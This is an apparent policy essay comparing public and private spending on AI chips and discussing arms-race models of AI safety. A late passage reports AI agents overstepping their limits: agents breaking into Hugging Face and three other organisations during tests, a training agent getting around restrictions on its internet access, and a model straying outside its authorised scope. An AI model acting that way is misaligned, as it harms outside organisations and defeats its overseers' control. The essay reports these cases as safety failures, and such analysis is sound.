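In South Korea, universities and public research institutes get the state's GPUs for free, while companies pay 5% to 10% of the market price. In September 2026, only 51.8% of the 10,104 chips allocated from the 2025 purchase were in use, according to Telecompaper's *Half of South Korea's government-backed GPUs remain unused*. Based on the average cost per chip in 2025, the idle chips cost about 550 billion won ($410 million).

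ServerNews' *Южная Корея раздала более 10 000 ИИ-ускорителей* reports chip utilization of 80.6% at large companies, 61.2% at research institutes, 46.1% at start-ups and 42.1% at universities. Free access may encourage universities to keep chips they don't need, but it can't be the whole explanation, since start-ups pay something and use theirs almost as little. They may lack the engineers and data to keep so many chips busy.

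Research projects use computers in bursts, so nobody should expect 100% utilization. Still, the agency in charge had not taken back any chips, although its rules allow it to, and small research teams were complaining of a shortage. It has now promised to review the worst cases. China also has idle chips alongside unmet demand, but South Korea's problem should be easier to fix because one agency allocates all the chips.

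### India, the European Union, Britain and the Gulf

The programmes in these places differ a lot in how much the state pays and what it gets. The table shows the position in 2025.

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Who owns or runs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | 104bn rupees ($1.25bn) over five years, partly for compute | about 34,000 offered, mostly Nvidia | private cloud companies |
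| JUPITER, Germany | €500m from the EU and Germany | about 24,000 Nvidia GH200s | EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing body, with a German laboratory |
| EU AI gigafactories | €20bn fund, planned | about 100,000 at each of four or five sites | public-private consortia, not yet chosen |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | £225m | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | University of Bristol |
| G42, United Arab Emirates | no total published | up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s licensed | state-backed company |
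| Humain, Saudi Arabia | no total published | up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s licensed | state-owned company |

India's government subsidises the use of AI chips instead of buying them itself. When a start-up or university rents time from an approved cloud company, the government pays up to 40% of the bill. Ministers say they want compute to be cheap and AI models to work in Indian languages. The subsidy puts little public money at risk if demand is weak, and it cost very little at first. For the 2024–25 financial year, the government budgeted 5.5 billion rupees for the whole IndiaAI Mission, then cut its estimate to 1.7 billion (about $20 million).

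The EU has announced the largest figure. At a Paris summit in February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen launched InvestAI, which is meant to "mobilise" €200 billion for AI. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of that, and only the €20 billion gigafactory fund was aimed directly at large computing sites. By June the Commission had received 76 non-binding expressions of interest in building them. The JUPITER supercomputer, which opened in September 2025, is a better guide to what Europe had actually bought. Scientists share it for climate models and other research as well as AI.

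These plans can easily change with a government, as they did in Britain. In August 2024 the Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had not funded them. Within a year it had promised £750 million for an Edinburgh supercomputer after all, and a twentyfold increase in public AI computing capacity by 2030. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said the expansion was meant to bring economic growth and that he wanted Britain to be an AI "maker" and not a "taker". The Isambard-AI supercomputer, which the previous government had begun, opened in July 2025.

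The Gulf states will buy the most chips if their plans go ahead, and the United States is most directly involved there. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The Emirates would reportedly receive up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The licences that the US Commerce Department announced that November covered far fewer chips, as the table shows. Before the visit, G42 had in effect sided with the United States over China by selling its Chinese investments and agreeing to remove Huawei equipment, which helped it win American approval to buy Nvidia chips.

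### Which motives the evidence supports

Of the possible motives for these purchases, the hope of building domestic industry has the most direct support. South Korea's science ministry says its purchases will help make the country one of the world's top three AI powers. *과기부, 29.6조 편성…'AI 대전환' 9.4조 투입* (이) reports a target of rising from fifth to third place in AI competitiveness by 2030. British ministers have often claimed third place for Britain, so there may be a second, smaller race behind the two leaders, although none of these budgets cites a particular competitor's purchase as its reason.

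Governments also seem to want the chips for industry and public services, judging by how they allocate them. Most of South Korea's 2027 GPU money is for an AI model that could compete with the best in the world. Another 250 billion won will help pay for chatbots for the general public, including rent on about 2,000 B200s. The government also gave the chatbot project 512 of its own GPUs, according to Herald Business' *Gov't to allocate 520 GPUs to new AI projects*.

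Fear of being cut off from American technology is real, and Bego documents it best for Europe. In February 2025 the Trump administration reportedly threatened to end Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service, during negotiations over minerals. Three American companies hold about 70% of the European cloud storage market, and American law can compel them to hand over data stored abroad. In a March 2026 poll, 86% of Europeans thought it plausible that Washington would restrict their access to important technology without warning.

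But most of the responses Bego lists concern software and cloud services. The Dutch defence ministry is building its own cloud, for example, and the French government is replacing American video-conferencing tools. The threat over Starlink can't have caused InvestAI, which was announced before the threat became public, though it may have strengthened support for the gigafactories. The American chip limits of January 2025 are a more plausible influence, since they came a month before InvestAI and applied directly to much of the EU.

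China plays a smaller part in these fears. Bego mentions similar European concern about Chinese technology and supply chains, but China could not cut off the Nvidia chips these governments are buying. It could interrupt the supply of some related materials and components.

The evidence for a defence motive is weak, at least for the chips counted here. South Korea's ministers cite US–China technology rivalry as a reason to develop domestic semiconductors for weapons. Lee promised a military built around AI, robots and drones, but in a separate part of his budget speech. After its high-tech weapons seemed to underperform in clashes with Pakistan, India set up a technology fund and expanded support for defence start-ups, according to Bego. Those schemes are separate from the subsidised GPU pool. Any of these governments could later use its data centres for military work, and some may already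 do so without disclosing it.

### The dependence that remains

Nearly all the chips in both tables are Nvidia designs, and TSMC makes their processors in Taiwan. South Korea's three GPU budgets total 7.4 trillion won, or $5.6 billion, and much of that will go to Nvidia. The money helps Nvidia pay for its next generation of chips and gives it another reason to favour large customers. A government that buys Nvidia hardware to be less dependent on the United States also strengthens an American company it depends on.

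In June 2026, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips would probably be late and that Seoul would ask the company for priority, according to CNA's *South Korea to seek priority supply of Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs*. In November, after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, Bae's ministry met the company and assured the public that the planned 260,000 GPUs were still coming, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia confirms planned supply of GPUs to S. Korea despite Huang's resignation* (2026).

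The purchases give countries some protection against American restrictions. If Washington blocked American cloud services, researchers in Seoul or Bristol could keep using the machines in their own country. The purchases protect much less well against a chip embargo, which would do damage more slowly as countries went without spare parts, software support and replacements. Within a few years their machines would be far behind. The Gulf campuses offer less protection against losing cloud access, because American companies are due to use most of their capacity.

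Seoul's main reply to this criticism is that Korean chips will gradually take over some of the work. Bae says that Korean-designed accelerators called neural processing units (NPUs) will reduce the reliance on Nvidia, and that government offices will adopt them first. Officials plan to run civil servants' AI assistants on NPUs and compare their cost and performance with those of GPUs, according to *공무원 AI도 국산 NPU로…범정부 인프라 다변화 속도* (한, 2026). This approach is much gentler than China's ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded projects, and less likely to leave public bodies with chips that don't suit their work.

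The budget suggests that independence is some way off. 서울신문's *3대 메가프로젝트·AI에 21.3조…李정부 '성장 승부수' 띄운다* (2026) reports that the 2027 proposal includes 20 billion won of new money to make Korean NPUs and AI software work together. The Vera Rubin purchase is more than 190 times as large. The comparison is a little unfair, because other budget lines also support chip research, and total support for the semiconductor industry rises to 3.4 trillion won. But much of that money is for factories and their infrastructure, and none of it will provide a substitute for Vera Rubin in 2027.

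Unlike India and Britain, South Korea makes a product that Nvidia needs. Samsung and SK Hynix produce most of the world's high-bandwidth memory. The 2027 budget creates a 162.3 trillion won fund, financed mostly by extra tax revenue from the chip boom. Under the proposal, 8.3 trillion won of the science ministry's money comes from this fund. Some of the money for Nvidia's GPUs may therefore come from taxes on Samsung and SK Hynix, which sell memory to Nvidia.

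## How large the budgets are, and how much of the growth in compute they explain

Public AI budgets are large by the standards of the AI winters, but small compared with those of the companies that own most of the chips. South Korea's 2027 GPU budget of $2.9 billion is nearly three times what DARPA spent on Strategic Computing in a decade. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend $2.9 billion on capital expenditure in less than a day and a half.

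### The AI winters beside the present

The table makes American public spending comparable across years. The third column converts old amounts to 2026 dollars using the official consumer price index. The last column gives spending per million dollars of GDP, because percentages for the 1980s would start with several zeros. The conversions are rounded, and those for 2026 use estimates because the year is not over.

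| US public spending on AI | Dollars of the time | 2026 dollars | Per $1m of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA speech research cut in the mid-1970s, per year | about $3m | about $18m | $2 |
| DARPA AI and robotics, 1987 (peak) | $47m | about $135m | $10 |
| DARPA AI and robotics, 1989 (trough) | under $31m | under $85m | under $6 |
| Strategic Computing, yearly average | about $100m | about $270m | $18 |
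| All federal AI grants and contracts, 2013–2024, yearly average | $1.7bn | $1.9bn | $78 |
| The same, 2024 alone | $5.9bn | $6.2bn | $200 |
| Pentagon's AI infrastructure request for 2027 | $46.0bn | $46.0bn | about $1,400 |

The figures for 2013 to 2024 total $20.4 billion and come from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Its researchers used federal award records and counted only money committed after AI work first appeared in an award. Grants made up 78% of the total, mostly from the health department and the National Science Foundation. The median grant was $304,000, so little of this money can have bought large machines. The rows also describe different stages of a budget, since Stanford HAI counted obligations and the $46 billion is only a request.

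Without adjusting for inflation, the request is 460 times Strategic Computing's yearly average. Adjusted for inflation, it is about 170 times as large. Relative to the size of the economy, it is nearly 80 times as large, which is probably the fairest measure of national effort. The money DARPA cut from AI and robotics between 1987 and 1989 would be worth about $55 million a year today, enough to buy the equivalent of about 660 Nvidia B200s at the prices in South Korea's 2026 budget.

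China's draft plan of 2 trillion yuan would average 400 billion yuan a year, or a little under 0.3% of Chinese GDP. That is about twice the Pentagon's request as a share of American GDP, but bank loans and private capital would cover part of the Chinese total.

### What a million dollars bought in 1988 and in 2026

Budgets alone are a poor guide to computing power over such a long period, because arithmetic has become much cheaper. The Cray Y-MP, one of the fastest computers on sale in 1988, cost about $20 million and could do at most about 2.7 billion operations a second, or about 130 million for each million dollars.

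*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) uses a figure of 22 billion 16-bit operations a second per dollar for today's AI chips, based on Nvidia's H100. South Korea's 2026 budget allows about $83,000 for the equivalent of one B200, which performs about 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 27 billion per dollar.

| Machine | Precision | Operations a second per $1m |
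|---|---|---|
| Cray Y-MP, 1988 | 64-bit | about 130 million |
| El Capitan, 2024 | 64-bit | about 3 quadrillion (3 × 10^15) |
| Nvidia chips in South Korea's 2026 budget | 16-bit | about 27 quadrillion (2.7 × 10^16) |

A million dollars now buys roughly 20 million times as much computing as in 1988 at the same precision, and about 200 million times as much at the lower precision that suits AI. The Connection Machine was better value than the Cray on problems that suited it, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, but that difference is small compared with these increases. If DARPA had spent all of Strategic Computing's $1 billion on Crays, they could have done about 130 billion operations a second in total. A single H100 can do over 200 times as many, even at 64 bits.

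If the Pentagon spent all of its $46 billion on chips, it would get about 90 billion times as much computing power as $100 million bought in 1988. The larger budget accounts for a factor of 460 and cheaper arithmetic for a factor of 200 million. Even a government that had never cut AI funding in the 1970s or 1980s could not have bought enough computing power then to build a modern language model.

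Higher spending has contributed much more to the growth in computing power since 2019. According to Pilz and colleagues, the performance of the leading AI systems grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year after inflation. Performance per dollar therefore grew only about 30% a year. Colossus was 57 times as fast as Summit, the leading AI machine of 2019, and cost 35 times as much. Governments may get discounts that private buyers don't, which would exaggerate the rise in cost, but most of the recent growth clearly came from higher spending.

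### What the four companies spend

After their first-quarter results, the four largest American spenders together planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans at about $640 billion in January, $720–745 billion in July and $720–740 billion in October. Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion in October only because other companies were late delivering data-centre capacity.

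The four companies have already spent much of this money, with $496.7 billion going out in the first nine months of 2026, 93% more than a year earlier, according to the Turkish report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Fitzgerald's total for the same months is over $515 billion, perhaps because he counts some leases as well as purchases.

If Congress granted the whole $46 billion, the money would equal about 23 days of these companies' capital spending. The $7.2 billion of federal AI contracts in 2026 equals less than four days. These comparisons somewhat overstate the companies' domestic spending on AI, because capital spending also includes things like Amazon's warehouses, and some of their data centres are abroad. But no plausible adjustment would bring public spending close to theirs.

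### How much of the world's compute governments own

Pilz and colleagues still have the best historical data on who owns AI supercomputers. They searched Google for these systems in consecutive 12-day periods from 2019, used a language model to extract names and chip counts, and checked each system by hand. They classed a system as public if a government or university owned it, and as mixed if the public and private sectors shared ownership or a government paid more than a quarter of the cost of a private project.

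In data maintained by the research group Epoch AI, the public share of computing power fell from about 60% in 2019 to about 15% in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of public machines still grew 1.8-fold a year, which would multiply it about 34 times in six years. Private computing power grew 2.7-fold a year, or nearly 400 times over the same period.

Measured by ownership, governments and universities account for about 15% of the growth in AI compute since 2019. This is almost the same as their share of the total today, because the world had so little AI compute in 2019. The true figure is probably lower, because the data cover only 10% to 20% of existing capacity and governments publish much more about their machines than companies do. Pilz and colleagues found about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. Because so much capacity is missing from the data,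 one large system can noticeably change the shares.

Epoch AI has since made a more complete count, starting from chip sales instead of known machines. Its researchers estimate how many leading AI chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have delivered, and divide them among owners using company statements, analysts' estimates and capital spending. They estimate that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25%, equivalent to about 5 million H100s.

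Private and state-owned Chinese buyers together had just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips. Pilz and colleagues put China's share at 15% in March 2025. They classified machines by location rather than owner, but that can't explain a threefold difference, so neither figure deserves much confidence.

The remaining 24% or so belongs to others, including xAI, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, and the American national laboratories. Governments and universities outside China can therefore own at most about a quarter of the total, and almost certainly own far less. Nvidia attributes about 15% of its 2025 AI sales to "sovereign AI", but Epoch AI notes that companies seem to own most of those chips too, as in South Korea.

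Ownership is an imperfect measure of a government's role, because a state could cause others to buy chips without owning any itself. A ministry that rents computing time from Microsoft doesn't own the chips it uses, and a company's tax relief doesn't appear in either count.

### Which came first

Governments led at first. In 2019 the largest AI machines were scientific supercomputers such as Summit, which had 27,648 Nvidia accelerators. Pilz and colleagues think companies overtook them because products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's coding assistant Copilot showed that AI could make money. In their account, investment paid for larger machines, which produced better models, which attracted customers and more investment. Their explanation does not include rivalry between states, but they did not test for it.

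The dates support them. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion on capex in 2024. The entire federal government committed $5.9 billion to AI that year, mostly in research grants. Stargate, the full tax write-off for servers and the Pentagon's request came later. The CHIPS Act came earlier, but the factories it subsidised had hardly begun to make AI chips.

Governments paid for parallel computers and research on neural networks decades before either was profitable. Without that work, the AI boom might have come later, though nobody can say by how many years.

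The companies point to customer demand. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported strong growth in Alphabet's and Microsoft's cloud businesses in October. Amazon's cloud revenue grew 39% in a year, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times.

But customer demand may not explain all of the spending. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left over after capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short, and the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after investors saw the results. Companies that keep spending in those conditions are probably afraid of falling behind one another. That would be a spending race like the one in Richardson's model, but between firms in the same country.

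### Whether governments follow their rivals

US federal AI spending has not clearly grown fastest when rivalry with China was most intense, as it should have if rivalry drove public budgets. According to Stanford HAI's yearly figures, spending grew by about 80% in 2018, the first full year after China published its plan to lead the world in AI, but it had nearly doubled the year before. Growth then slowed for two years and jumped to almost 100% in 2021, when health research grants were rising steeply. In 2023 and 2024, after the chip controls and ChatGPT had drawn wide attention to competition with China, growth was only about 20% a year. Spending on secret programmes could have grown differently, but it would have to be very large to reverse the pattern.

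AI contract spending rose faster in Britain and Germany, which are outside the main rivalry, than in the United States, though from a much lower level. Stanford HAI found that Britain made 28% of its 2013–2024 AI contract commitments in 2024, and Germany 40%, compared with 18% for the United States. The European figures are less reliable because they often record the maximum value of a contract, not what the government paid.

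State-backed AI supercomputers follow much the same pattern. Between 2018 and 2025, their number rose from 3 to 44 in Europe and Central Asia, and rose nearly sevenfold to 41 in North America. China had the most, with 85. A count of machines doesn't account for their size, and European governments may be reacting to both superpowers. Still, a country evidently doesn't need to be in the lead, or close to it, to start buying AI hardware.

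The best-known cases of one government answering another are also less impressive when set side by side.

| Rival's step | Spending decision that followed | Gap | Likely effect of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan announces the Fifth Generation, October 1981 | Congress funds Strategic Computing, December 1983 | 26 months | strong in Congress, weak at DARPA |
| Japan's Earth Simulator takes first place, June 2002 | Congress provides $30m for supercomputing, late 2004 | about 30 months | real but very small |
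| US restricts AI chip exports, October 2022 | Third phase of China's Big Fund, May 2024 | 19 months | perhaps $6bn of $47.5bn |
| DeepSeek releases its model, January 2025 | Stargate announcement | 1 day | none |
| Pentagon requests $46bn, April 2026 | Reports of China's 2 trillion yuan plan, June 2026 | 2 months | probably none |

In the last case, China's legislature had adopted the wider five-year plan in March, a month before the Pentagon published its request. Each government presumably prepared its plan without having seen the other's. Five cases are too few for statistical analysis, and commentators mention these five because they look like reactions, so a representative sample would probably show even weaker links.

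### What companies would have built anyway

We can estimate what some of the policies were worth, although we can't observe an American AI industry without the rivalry with China. The full write-off for servers amounts to a discount of about 2.3%. If companies buy 2.3% more equipment when it is 2.3% cheaper, the write-off adds about $17 billion to the roughly $730 billion of capex planned for 2026. If they are twice as sensitive to price, it adds $34 billion. The four companies' capex has risen by about $480 billion since 2024, so the write-off would explain between 3% and 7% of the increase.

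Faster permits and federal land are harder to value. They could matter more than money, because a company with plenty of cash may still lack electricity or a finished building. Microsoft's lower forecast in October shows that such delays already hold back spending. But few of the sites offered since 2025 can be running yet, so these policies cannot explain much of the growth so far.

Export controls reduced China's compute but may have changed the world total little. While accelerators were scarce, Nvidia could use most of the production capacity it could not use for China to supply customers elsewhere, and American companies probably gained some compute as a result. The transfer was not perfect, since Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and commitments.

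Arms-race politics may also have protected companies from regulation that would have slowed them down, an effect that can't be measured in dollars. Even if that effect was large, most of the American build-out would probably have happened anyway. The companies already had customers and cash, and feared each other, before the federal government gave them much help.

### Whether state money attracts private money

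The Chinese state is more closely involved in investment, so it could have more influence over private investors. The most detailed evidence concerns its government guidance funds. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced money from 1,863 of these funds through up to four layers of other funds to the companies that received it. The funds had a total of $912 billion by mid-2023, and $184 billion of it went to 9,623 AI companies.

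The $184 billion is far more than Acharya and Arnold's estimate of $2 billion to $8 billion for 2018 would suggest, even over many years. One reason is probably that Beraja and colleagues defined AI very broadly. They identified AI firms by keywords in official company registrations, including "big data" and "automation", and counted 1.4 million such firms in China. Most of the money therefore did not buy compute, and much of it may not have gone to what most people would call AI.

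Private funds also invested in 4,115 of the 9,623 companies, and in about 71% of those cases the government money came first. The order alone is weak evidence that public money attracts private money. Government funds tended to choose companies that had produced less software, while private funds preferred those that had produced more. A fund that backs companies at an earlier stage will usually invest first, even if its investment doesn't attract others. The 71% also excludes the other 5,508 companies, more than half of the total, which received government money but no private venture capital in the data.

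Stronger evidence is that private investors were much more likely to follow when a government fund had picked a company directly than when the money had reached it through another fund. The effect was strongest for companies that had produced little software. If only the cash mattered, the route should make less difference. Beraja and colleagues conclude that private investors treat the government's choice as information about which companies will do well.

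That information could be about the company or about its political connections. An investor may reasonably expect a state-backed firm to win contracts and permits, whether or not its technology is good. After the investment, the companies' software production rose by around 500% by the end of 2023, slightly more than that of companies with private backing. But they started from a lower base, and the number of programs is a poor measure of their value.

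The study's main limitation for explaining the growth of compute is that it follows individual companies. A private fund that invests in one AI firm after the state does may be using money it would otherwise have put into another, so total investment in AI may not have risen. Beraja and colleagues call their findings descriptive and cite other research in which public support displaced private spending. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the study, *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, says it "remains unclear" whether the results justify such large investments.

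The EU is about to try something similar with hardware. Its €20 billion fund would cover roughly a third of the capital cost of each AI gigafactory, according to the think tank interface, so every public euro is supposed to bring in about two private ones. Even if the private money arrives, some of it may come from companies that would have built data centres in Europe anyway.

When chips are scarce, government purchases displace other buyers more directly. If factories are already producing all the accelerators they can, a government that buys 10,000 leaves 10,000 fewer for other customers. Its order may raise prices and eventually encourage more production, but in the first year or two it mainly changes who owns the chips.

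### How large an AI Manhattan Project could get

Governments have spent far more on technology when they thought it necessary. Berg and Ho estimate that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost 0.4% of American GDP in its most expensive year. NASA's spending reached about 0.8% at the height of the Apollo programme to land people on the Moon.

| Spending in one year | Who pays | Share of US GDP | Amount at recent GDP |
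|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, peak | government | 0.4% | $122bn |
| NASA at the peak of Apollo | government | 0.8% | $244bn |
| Federal AI contracts, 2026 | government | 0.02% | $7.2bn |
| Pentagon's AI request for 2027 | government, if Congress agrees | 0.14% | $46bn |
| Capex planned by four companies, 2026 | private | about 2.3% | $720–740bn |

The Pentagon's request is about a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share and less than a fifth of Apollo's, and the Pentagon would take several years to spend it. The four companies' capital spending is nearly three times Apollo's peak share, but unlike Apollo, which had one goal and no customers, it has many commercial purposes.

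In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run an Apollo-sized project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, with 80% going to hardware and value for money improving by 30% a year. The project would train a single model on all its chips for 100 days, at 40% of their maximum speed and 8-bit precision, using about 1.2 × 10^29 operations.

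They also added up the Nvidia chips that American companies were likely to own by then. Those chips would be equivalent to 27 million H100s and could perform about 3 × 10^29 operations in the same 100 days. Their final estimate was 2 × 10^29 operations, roughly 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4 and about 500 times the largest training run at the time. The project would put the United States about two years ahead of the existing trend.

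Electricity is the most doubtful part. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho note that a power station of over 3 gigawatts has usually taken about five years to build. They think the government could supply the power by using emergency powers and the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027. Pilz and colleagues were less optimistic and thought a 9-gigawatt system would probably face severe problems with permits and equipment even in 2030.

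Almost every other assumption also makes the estimate larger. Berg and Ho assume that the project has full political support, takes over the companies' chips and keeps receiving new ones from Taiwan, even though a crisis over Taiwan is one of the more likely reasons for starting it. They also assume that its purchases do not raise prices and that its engineers lose little time on the smaller trial runs that usually come before a big one. They mention most of these problems and say they are not predicting such a project, so 2 × 10^29 is best read as an upper bound.

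About half of the two-year gain would come from bringing existing chips under one organisation. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so a good deal of capacity would be available for this. A national project could therefore enlarge the biggest training run far more than it enlarged the total supply of chips.

The money in the estimate already looks modest. Berg and Ho expected American buyers to spend about $230 billion a year on AI hardware, so an Apollo-sized budget would have roughly matched the whole private market. Epoch AI now says worldwide AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year. SpaceX, which has taken over xAI, plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027, according to Finance.ua. If it does, one company will spend more in a year than NASA would if it received the same share of GDP today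 as at the peak of Apollo.

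## The risks of a spending race, and the case for running it

The danger of a spending race depends largely on what the competitors do to stay ahead. A developer that fears losing may neglect safety. A government may misread its rival, buy machines nobody needs, or give the rival a reason to attack the machines.

### How competitors trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

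Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum ability, µ, sets how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, dropping precautions is the easiest way to win.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Both start with safety at 0.8. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning instead of losing is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds 0.01 to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss for either team, so both keep cutting until the two are equal, at s = 0.5, where the chance of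 disaster is 50%. Both teams would have done better at full safety, where each would still have won half the time.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), capped at 1. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with µ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Disaster risk if no capability is known | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
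|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, although extra teams can help when ability matters a lot and each team knows only its own ability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that cut corners on safety. Surprisingly, the danger also rises when teams know more about their own and each other's abilities. A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by cutting corners, and teams that learn they are evenly matched try to undercut each other on safety.

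These percentages are not forecasts, and they rest on an especially strong assumption that the team with the highest score is certain to win. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) replace this assumption with a contest in which luck plays a part. Their decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a small lead improves a state's chances. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 in the score gives a state about a 65% chance of winning.

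In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer, because rivals that are far apart learn of the gap and compete less. Knowing nothing is at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability, but every serious AI developer knows something about its own capability. Future inspections of data centres should therefore help if luck and new ideas count for more than slight advantages in compute. If slight advantages decide the race, inspectors who find the United States and China evenly matched could frighten both into cutting corners.

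A large lead can also be risky. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when a lagging state deploys a dangerous technology before it has learned to control it. The laggard waits until it has caught up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or if it is not very capable. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the paper also found that a wider gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. Export controls are meant to widen the gap, and their critics say that they also increase China's grievance. If the critics are right, the controls produce the combination that the paper found dangerous, a wider gap and high enmity. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' own model, however, a wide gap that both sides know about makes them more careful.

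### A model of the companies' race

Companies, unlike states, compete mainly for customers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a "takeoff period", when AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to outperforming human scientists in every field. Each laboratory gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

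In Gan's main example, the racing laboratories pass through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A rule limiting the share of compute that every laboratory spends on more capable models would extend the period to 69 months and reduce the risk to about 4%. The delay helps because it gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous systems arrive. About 65% of the difference in risk comes from competition for commercial leadership, and the rest arises because each laboratory ignores the danger it imposes on the others.

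The 75% risk at full speed is an assumption taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If that risk were 25%, the contest would explain 44% of the difference. If it were below about 12%, no level of competition in the model would lead the companies to choose the racing speed Gan assumes. The model is better evidence about why companies hurry than about how likely a catastrophe is.

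### What companies and governments did in 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that, under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* behaves similarly when capabilities are public. It takes more precautions the further ahead it is, and almost none when its nearest rival is level with it.

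Companies did stop some work later that year, after their own systems attacked outsiders. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It halted cyber evaluations with outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

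OpenAI announced a broader pause in September, after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Reuters.

The pauses count against the bleakest version of the race model, because companies stopped work without waiting for their competitors to stop. But the pauses were short and came after the damage was done. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the shelved model, on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run. A pause of a few weeks is a small sacrifice compared with the extra 51 months in Gan's example.

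Anthropic's policy and the pauses mainly concern rivalry between firms, most of which are American. President Trump's response reflects rivalry between states. On 26 September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

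The rivalry with China can prolong the race between companies. A company that would slow down if its competitors did needs a rule that binds all of them, and its government is the obvious body to make one. If the government refuses because of China, the companies keep racing, even though the government has spent almost nothing on the race. This effect of the rivalry may matter more than any item in the federal budget.

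### The missile gap

The missile gap of about 1960 is the classic case of a government misjudging its rival. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

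By 1961, when American officials learned that Khrushchev had been bluffing, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. His boast made him look stronger for a while, but it also encouraged a far richer country to build missiles.

Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the rapid American build-up to the mistaken estimate. The dates only partly support this. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it deployed at least 96% of them after it knew it was ahead. Officials had ordered some of these earlier, and the Soviet Union was still a dangerous enemy. But a government reacting only to Soviet numbers would have cut its plans when the estimate fell from hundreds to four. The error helped start the programme, and other interests, including the Air Force's, probably helped keep it going.

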